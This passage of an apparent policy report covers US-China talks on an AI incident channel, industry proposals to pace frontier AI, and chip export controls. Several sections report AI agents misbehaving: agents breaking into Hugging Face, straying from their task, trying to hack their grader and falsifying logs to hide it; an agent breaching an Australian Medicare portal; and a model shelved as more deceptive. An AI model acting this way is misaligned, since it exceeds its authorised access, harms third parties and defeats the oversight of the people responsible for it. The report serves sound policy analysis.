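The summit's main document was a peace declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin. It covers United Nations reform, fuel supplies, legal immunity for officials and the dangers of nuclear war, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

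The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent said in a CNBC television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Xinhua's account, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), partly supports it. In that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions.

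Bessent's account does not make clear which decisions the understanding covers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of launching a "major military operation". The broader wording would apply to a drone that selects its own target, while the narrower one would let that drone fire as long as a person had ordered the campaign.

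Involvement is also a weaker condition than control, because a person can be involved in a decision without really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains open |
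|---|---|---|
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | A written statement by the two presidents | How either side could check |
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September 2026) | Written summaries by both governments | The agenda, and whether the November exchange took place |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Written summaries by both governments | What counts as an incident, who answers and when the channel opens |
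| A memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | The Chinese summary | When the armed forces will conclude it |
| An exchange of methods for testing models (November 2026) | Bessent's prepared speech, as something he expected | What each side would share |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions it covers and what the person has to do |
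| Guardrails for AI (November 2026) | Trump's remarks to reporters | Which guardrails |

### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has explained how the channel would operate, but analysts have described parts of it. Two incidents in 2026 help to test their ideas. In the first, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. In the second, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data.

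The direct victims were an American company and the Australian government, so neither case would obviously have led to a call between Washington and Beijing. But suppose similar agents, made by an American company, entered a large Chinese hospital's network.

Someone would first have to detect the intrusion. The developer could check what its agents had done, while the hospital might know only that files were missing or machines had stopped. At Hugging Face, however, the agents tampered with the evidence. A developer that relied on logs altered in a similar way might honestly tell its government that nothing had happened.

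The developer would then have to report the incident at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, the breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a company took three months to tell Washington about the Chinese hospital, Beijing would have to decide how to respond long before any warning arrived.

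Officials would next check whether the incident meets an agreed threshold. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach, whose direct effects Australia's prime minister called minor, would meet the threshold Triolo suggests but probably not the one Chan expects.

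A low threshold would produce many warnings, each exposing something about the weaknesses of a country's AI companies to a rival. A high threshold would leave out the small incidents that give officials practice and might reveal a dangerous model early. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that a market crash or a stolen model would be even harder to classify. Beijing could call the theft of a model a commercial dispute while Washington calls it a threat to national security.

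Attribution is the hardest step because it requires finding out whose system caused the harm and whether anyone ordered it to. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The company's records could help, but Beijing would receive them from the government it suspected. A government that had ordered the attack could also blame a rogue AI agent.

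Washington could give Beijing the addresses and accounts that the agents were using, so that the hospital could block them, and say exactly when the developer would shut the agents down. This would be more useful than a denial. If the intrusion then stopped, Beijing would still not know that it had been an accident, since a deliberate attacker can stop too, but the harm would be over and there would be less reason to retaliate. The approach would fail if the agents had already copied themselves to servers that the developer did not control.

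A warning also has to reach someone who understands it. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. So far Bessent and He, who handle trade and finance, have led the talks on AI, and it is not clear that their ministries would run the channel.

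Finally, Beijing would have to reply, at least to confirm that it had received the warning and describe what it could see. Ideally, it would also hold off on retaliation while both sides investigated. A good channel could shorten the week of uncertainty in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, but it couldn't guarantee that either government would believe what the other said.

Other governments are not part of the channel. Australia was the injured party in the Medicare case, but the September agreement would not require either power to warn it. A middle power that wants warnings will need its own arrangement with the companies or their home governments.

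### What the military hotlines suggest

The US and Chinese armed forces already have ways to talk in a crisis, but these channels have a mixed record. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing responded by cancelling talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, just when a clash near Taiwan had become more likely. High-level military contact resumed only after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023.

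An AI channel could be cut off in the same way. Putting civilians in charge would not necessarily protect it, since Beijing also suspended talks with Washington on climate change and drugs in 2022. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing now that technical staff will keep answering the line even if their leaders break off the dialogue.

An AI channel might survive a quarrel better than talks on safety at sea. A warning about a runaway agent is immediately useful to the country that receives it, while Beijing may see the maritime talks as helping American patrols that it wants to end. Triolo expects an incident channel to remain useful in tense periods, but thinks its durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that expects its rival to exploit its warnings will soon stop sending them.

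An AI incident also differs from a collision at sea, where a naval commander normally knows where the ships are and can order them back. A government may learn from a company or from its rival that an American or Chinese AI agent is loose, and may be unable to stop it. The memorandum on military crisis communication planned in September would therefore not replace the AI channel. Some incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a military network, would fall under both, so the two governments would need to decide beforehand which line to use.

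### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. He still considers dialogue useful for understanding the risks and building confidence. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

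Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what each can do within its own system to reduce them. That would not require either side to trust the other or give anything up.

The Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments use the September talks to create an "AI red phone", define what counts as a genuine security threat from AI, set up a working group on pacing, commit to publishing research on how to keep AI under control, and issue a joint presidential statement about the danger of losing control. The governments agreed to create the phone line and set a date for more talks, but on risks and benefits in general rather than pacing. The other proposals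 do not appear in either government's summary.

Since May, AI has gone from a marginal issue in US–China relations to a regular agenda item, which favours Sisson's view. The 2024 nuclear pledge also grew out of years of talks that had seemed unpromising, and if Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi have extended its principle to other military decisions. McGuire can reply that none of this has required either side to give up anything in the race. A real test of his view will come when an agreement requires one government to report an embarrassing accident or delay a model.

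The channel would still create some of what an agreement on pacing needs. Companies would have to report to their governments, officials would need a shared definition of dangerous behaviour, and technical staff in both countries would get to know one another. It would not provide verification, because a country that secretly broke a limit on AI development would be very unlikely to report the breach on the incident line. In RAND's repeated game, restraint depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating, and voluntary warnings do little to speed up detection.

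Beijing has a selfish reason to go further. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably worries less about its own AI companies than about an American one that rushes out an uncontrollable model. Such a model could cause nationwide chaos that threatens the party's rule. This would explain why Xi talks about human control. So far, though, he has asked for cooperation and security without offering to limit China's own progress.

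American officials have refused more openly. On 8 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a call for coordinated pacing, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He is reasoning like a player in a trust dilemma, and a credible Chinese offer could in principle change his position.

Trump's objection would be harder to meet. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice the AI Futures Project's estimate, and saw no reason for the leading country to open its technology to a rival. A Chinese promise to pause would meet Bessent's objection, but Trump might take it as another sign that the United States was winning.

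## AI companies offer to slow down: the pacing proposals of 2026

Four days after Bessent said that the United States could not pause, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei had considered a slowdown impossible as recently as January because he thought autocracies would keep going if democracies held back.

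Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had greatly accelerated its own development since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of their members for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

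He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying them to prepare for later dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But current models misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers could use "an extra year or two" to improve alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability.

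### Three steps and a limit

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who work inside each frontier company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. From inside a company, evaluators could check whether it was keeping its other promises, such as slowing down.

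Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes a range of possible deals. The easiest would ban uses that both sides fear, such as AI help with biological weapons. Harder ones would require testing before release, create a global standards body or limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI development would be much harder to reach, because each side could gain so much by cheating.

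Amodei also says American companies should slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and a crackdown on companies that copy American models. He believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years and make room for both sides to negotiate limits later.

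### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and drops to half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival gains half a month of progress every month, so it draws level after 12 months. By then the leader has made only six months of progress in a year, so it has delayed its own AI by six months.

Choosing a different speed would not increase the delay. If the leader works at a fraction *s* of full speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months. The leader falls behind its old schedule by (1 − *s*) months every month, so the total delay is always *L*. At three-quarters speed, a six-month lead lasts two years but still delays the leader by only six months.

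The leader may not get to use all of its six-month lead. If it is three months away from the dangerous level of capability at full speed, working at half speed delays it by only three months. To use the whole lead, it would have to slow to a third of full speed, and it would then reach that level at the same time as its rival.

Estimates of the actual lead vary. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Amodei wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet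 With A Press Office* (2026).

| Estimate | Lead in months | How long it lasts at half speed | Delay it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general benchmarks | About 3 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 12 to 14 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei, usual upper limit | 6 to 12 | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | 12 or more | 24 months or more | 12 months or more |

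Only the highest estimates of the American lead reach one year, the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two", and the United States would have to give up its entire lead to gain that time. Raschka and Epoch AI could compare only models that companies had released. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

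Which country leads also depends on what is measured. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. Kumari cites a White House report that credits the United States with 74% of the world's compute, but Chinese companies have learned to get more out of each chip. An advantage in compute could widen the US lead later, but it does not give the United States more time to slow down now.

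A single company could not slow down for as long, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a two-month lead over its nearest American rival could work at half speed for four months before the rival caught up. Domestic competition would therefore end its slowdown well before Chinese competition did.

### If the follower learns from the leader

These calculations assume that the follower would advance just as fast without the leader. That is doubtful because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing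 models.

In the extreme case, the follower only copies and always has what the leader had six months ago. When the leader drops to half speed, the follower spends the first six months copying work the leader did at full speed, so the gap shrinks from six months' worth of full-speed progress to three. After that, the follower has only half-speed progress to copy, so it slows down too. It never overtakes the leader, which can stay at half speed for as long as it likes.

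More realistically, the follower does some of its own research. In the next table, the leader starts six months ahead and works at half speed. The 70% figure is invented. The second row also assumes that distillation helps less as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy.

| How the follower advances | How long the lead lasts | Delay it buys |
|---|---|---|
| At full speed by its own efforts | 12 months | 6 months |
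| At 70% of full speed by its own efforts, with distillation supplying the rest at first | About 18 months | About 9 months |
| At 70% of full speed, after the leader blocks distillation | 30 months | 15 months |
| Only by copying | Indefinitely | As long as the leader continues |

The table suggests that distillation is closer to an argument for slowing down, although it is usually cited as an argument against, because it shows how quickly China can close a gap. The more a follower depends on the leader's models, the less it can do when the leader slows down, and blocking distillation could make Amodei's extra year achievable. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei allows if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself.

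Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stealing the leader's newest model, by contrast, would let a rival catch up at once, however slowly it had been moving before.

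### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq, Amodei turned the second step into a proposal for American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles, which UA.News describes in detail in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on the compute companies use to make models more capable.

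The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing similarly, as controlling when AI above a specified level is developed in a given jurisdiction. The group now thinks domestic rules might be a good place to start, although its *AI 2040* plan puts international coordination first.

To limit self-improvement, Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones, except for safety work. The regulator could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to the control rods that prevent a runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor.

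A 90-day wait before using a new model would delay research by less than 90 days, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose the previous model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.5 times normal speed. During the wait, the company does 180 days' worth of unaided research instead of 225. It could do the missing 45 days' worth in 18 days with the new model, so the wait sets it back by 18 days. If the new model would raise research to ten times normal speed, the same wait would set the company back by 72 days. The delay is longest when a model is a large improvement on its predecessor, which is also when people most need time to study it.

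Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would delay it by about 3 days in the first case and 11 in the second. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller research projects continue, which makes up for part of the delay.

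Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is about a tenth of his extra year. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier the same month.

### OpenAI's proposals for an international body

In July, before Amodei's first essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led international forum to set AI standards and assess the technology's capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that follow the rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman wanted the forum to govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He modeled it partly on global aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitored civilian nuclear power while Washington and Moscow built up their arsenals.

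The offer of access could attract middle powers, which would otherwise have to bargain with American companies one by one. But a forum can withhold only what its members control. China can already build strong models, so exclusion would be less of a threat to it than to a country with no frontier developer.

OpenAI became more explicit about slowing down in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote on its behalf that countries needed compatible ways to decide when and how development should slow or stop. He also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism linking national and international standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting rules.

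Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added a proposal to limit superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for restricting how far AI may surpass people and raising the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had dealt with the dangers of one level before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

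OpenAI suggests measuring those levels by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's later gains from tools and further training, and those gains may matter most for self-improvement.

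Enforcement is the weakest part of these plans. SiliconANGLE notes that AI companies train their models out of sight, unlike aircraft or enrichment plants, which inspectors can examine. According to UA.News, the November statement does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal at least names a regulator with the power to block a release.

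### Asking China to cooperate while containing it

Within two days of the September essay, Amodei had the support of his main American competitors, though none of them specified a pace. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

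Trump rejected the idea. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

Beijing was no more welcoming. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, though China's Foreign Ministry more often uses such language. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and to shut China out of global AI governance.

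The accusation has some basis in the essay, which calls for China to accept limits while the United States tries to slow it down with export controls. The New Indian Express contrasts this approach with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard stops racing because its fear of catastrophe grows rather than because it falls further behind. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could provoke the conflict that Amodei wants to prevent.

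Amodei's best defence is that nobody can count on China to cooperate. If Beijing refuses, export controls at least give American companies more time. A country that expects to lose may also prefer a treaty to an open race, provided the treaty protects it after its rival wins.

The timing is harder to defend, because Amodei expects the lead to widen over three to five years but fears a dangerous swarm within a year. The controls would antagonise China immediately but allow a slowdown only after the period when he most wants one.

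Companies can also influence Beijing by showing it evidence of the danger. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with China. Detailed accounts of how agents escaped control would help Chinese developers protect themselves and might persuade Chinese officials that a catastrophe is more likely than they had thought. Companies would have to leave out details that help an attacker, but they would not have to give China a better model.

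### What a company can do alone

A company can refuse to release a model. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

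This is better evidence of restraint than an endorsement, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. But the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for a successor. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse and prevents rivals from distilling it, but its developer can still use it for research and keep racing, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Two less visible measures may therefore matter more. OpenAI says it also paused training in September and lost ground to competitors as a result, and it now requires an alignment test before staff can use a new model widely.

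Evaluators can check such claims only if they have enough access. Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators may also lack independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state, while Anthropic invites its evaluators and keeps a narrow right to redact what they publish. A law could fix this by letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

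Reporting incidents burdens a company less than delaying a model. OpenAI supports a duty to notify any organisation whose security its models bypass during development or testing. It is also developing a framework for disclosing serious cases of misalignment. Regular reports of this kind would also provide information for the government incident channel.

### What holds companies back

Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that the leading companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down.

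Sacks is right that any company may legally delay its own products. But a company that slows down alone takes all the losses, while everyone shares the safety it gains. He also argues that liability for damage already gives companies enough reason to be careful. Liability works best when the harm is moderate and the victims can sue, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Unhappy customers would not have punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident either, because the agents there attacked an outsider.

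Investors have not yet forced any AI company to speed up. Anthropic warned buyers before it went public that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, and it still raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose 5% on the day it announced the six-week training delay, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But one day's trading proves little, and shareholders might react differently if a rival used the delay to take Anthropic's customers.

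Companies could share the burden by slowing down together, but this could violate antitrust law. American law forbids competitors to agree on restricting what they sell, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Acting alike is legal if each company decides for itself. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

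Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test methods and incident reports. An agreement to limit the pace of development is closer to what the law forbids, so it would be safer for Congress to impose a limit on every company. That would also protect careful companies from being undercut by competitors.

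Congress has reasons to distrust the people asking for such a law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Rules that only large companies can afford would help Anthropic keep its lead. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic instead supports rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Such exemptions protect start-ups but do less for a large company just behind the leaders, which would face the same thresholds with less money.

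One proposal has already failed because of that rivalry. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August to oppose an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs, and the plan was dropped. Musk, who made one of those calls, endorsed Amodei's essay a month later.

The government can restrain AI companies when it wants to. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw both models for a time. The White House has also backed embedded evaluators in an accord with the industry, according to Amodei. But it opposes slowing down because it believes China would take the lead.

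Companies helped spread that belief. In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described them as brokers of the race narrative. Anthropic, for example, published two scenarios for 2028 that start from the premise that democracies must lead in AI. A company can cite the same Chinese threat to ask for export controls, public contracts or lighter regulation, and officials have few independent ways to check how large the threat is.

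The companies could make it easier to check how much Chinese developers rely on American models, because their records of customer traffic should show at least some of the distillation that American officials complain about. If those records suggested heavy reliance, Washington would have less reason to fear that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down.

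## What other countries can do: chip supply, alliances and regional conflict

The United States and China both still depend on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to make the most advanced AI chips. The governments of those four could slow the race by withholding what the companies supply. Other countries host data centres, buy AI services in bulk or take part in regional disputes that could draw the two powers into a war. But most of these countries depend on American AI, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can cut them off.

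### Who makes an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia design most advanced AI chips. Nvidia has no chip factory, so TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints its designs onto silicon wafers. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers, their light-sensitive coatings and the tools that apply the coatings. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package.

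None of these countries has ever cut off the United States, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Link | Who controls it | How soon a cut-off would hurt | How long replacement might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (Netherlands) | ASML, whose exports need Dutch licences | A year or more, or a few months if ASML also withheld spare parts and repairs | Ten years or more from scratch |
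| Coatings, wafers and coating tools (Japan) | A few companies, including JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Electron, under Japanese export law | Weeks to months, because some coatings do not keep for long | One to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | SK Hynix and Samsung, with the American company Micron as a smaller supplier | Weeks to months | Two to four years |
| Fabrication and packaging (Taiwan) | TSMC, under Taiwanese export law | Almost at once | Three to five years or more for most of the volume, though TSMC already has a plant in Arizona |

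A cut-off at any one link would stop most new chips, but existing data centres would keep running.

Washington could also retaliate. ASML relies on light sources from California, and American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, as Brookings points out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, wrote several such rules in December 2024 to hold back China's chip industry. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the first American controls in October 2022 drew the Netherlands and Japan into the contest against their will. Under American pressure, these countries have so far used their position against China and not to slow American companies.

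Slowing both sides would be harder. China already cannot legally buy ASML's most advanced machines or Nvidia's best chips, so a new cut-off would almost entirely affect the United States and shrink its lead, which few American allies would want. Chip suppliers could do more to help create an off-ramp by making future deliveries conditional on limits that both Washington and Beijing accept.

### Buying chips and renting them

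The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to US customers, an outside US laboratory had to test the chips bound for China, and those chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

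Beijing then blocked most of the imports to make its companies use Chinese processors. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but it would still have helped Chinese developers. Refusing it looks more like a long-term plan for self-sufficiency than an attempt to reach superintelligence as fast as possible.

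Chinese companies had also found they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed in data centres. The rule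 was due to take effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that companies headquartered in the US are exempt and only have to report each month. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips.

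China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In 2025, China responded to American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which interrupted production in other countries too.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

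Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Americans got access back first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to let federal agencies test future models before release. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

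The immediate damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working. But Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model, and warns that companies may have to trace every internal tool that sends data to such a model. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

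Washington cut off the models within hours, while a halt in chip deliveries would take weeks or months to hurt American AI companies. If each side withheld what the other needed, the allies would therefore suffer first. The allies also couldn't rely on the companies' wish to keep foreign customers, since Anthropic objected to the order and still had to obey it.

Allies had a warning in April, when Anthropic first released Mythos to a small group so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the group included 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. When Anthropic wanted to admit more, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, a few American companies had been using the model for two months, while most foreign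 companies had no access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that the White House now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race.

### Help against China in return for guarantees

Forethought proposes that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea demand a lot from the United States in return for their chips, factories and diplomatic support. It thinks China could still reach superintelligence before the United States, or win the industrial expansion that follows. While Washington fears this, it needs its allies' help.

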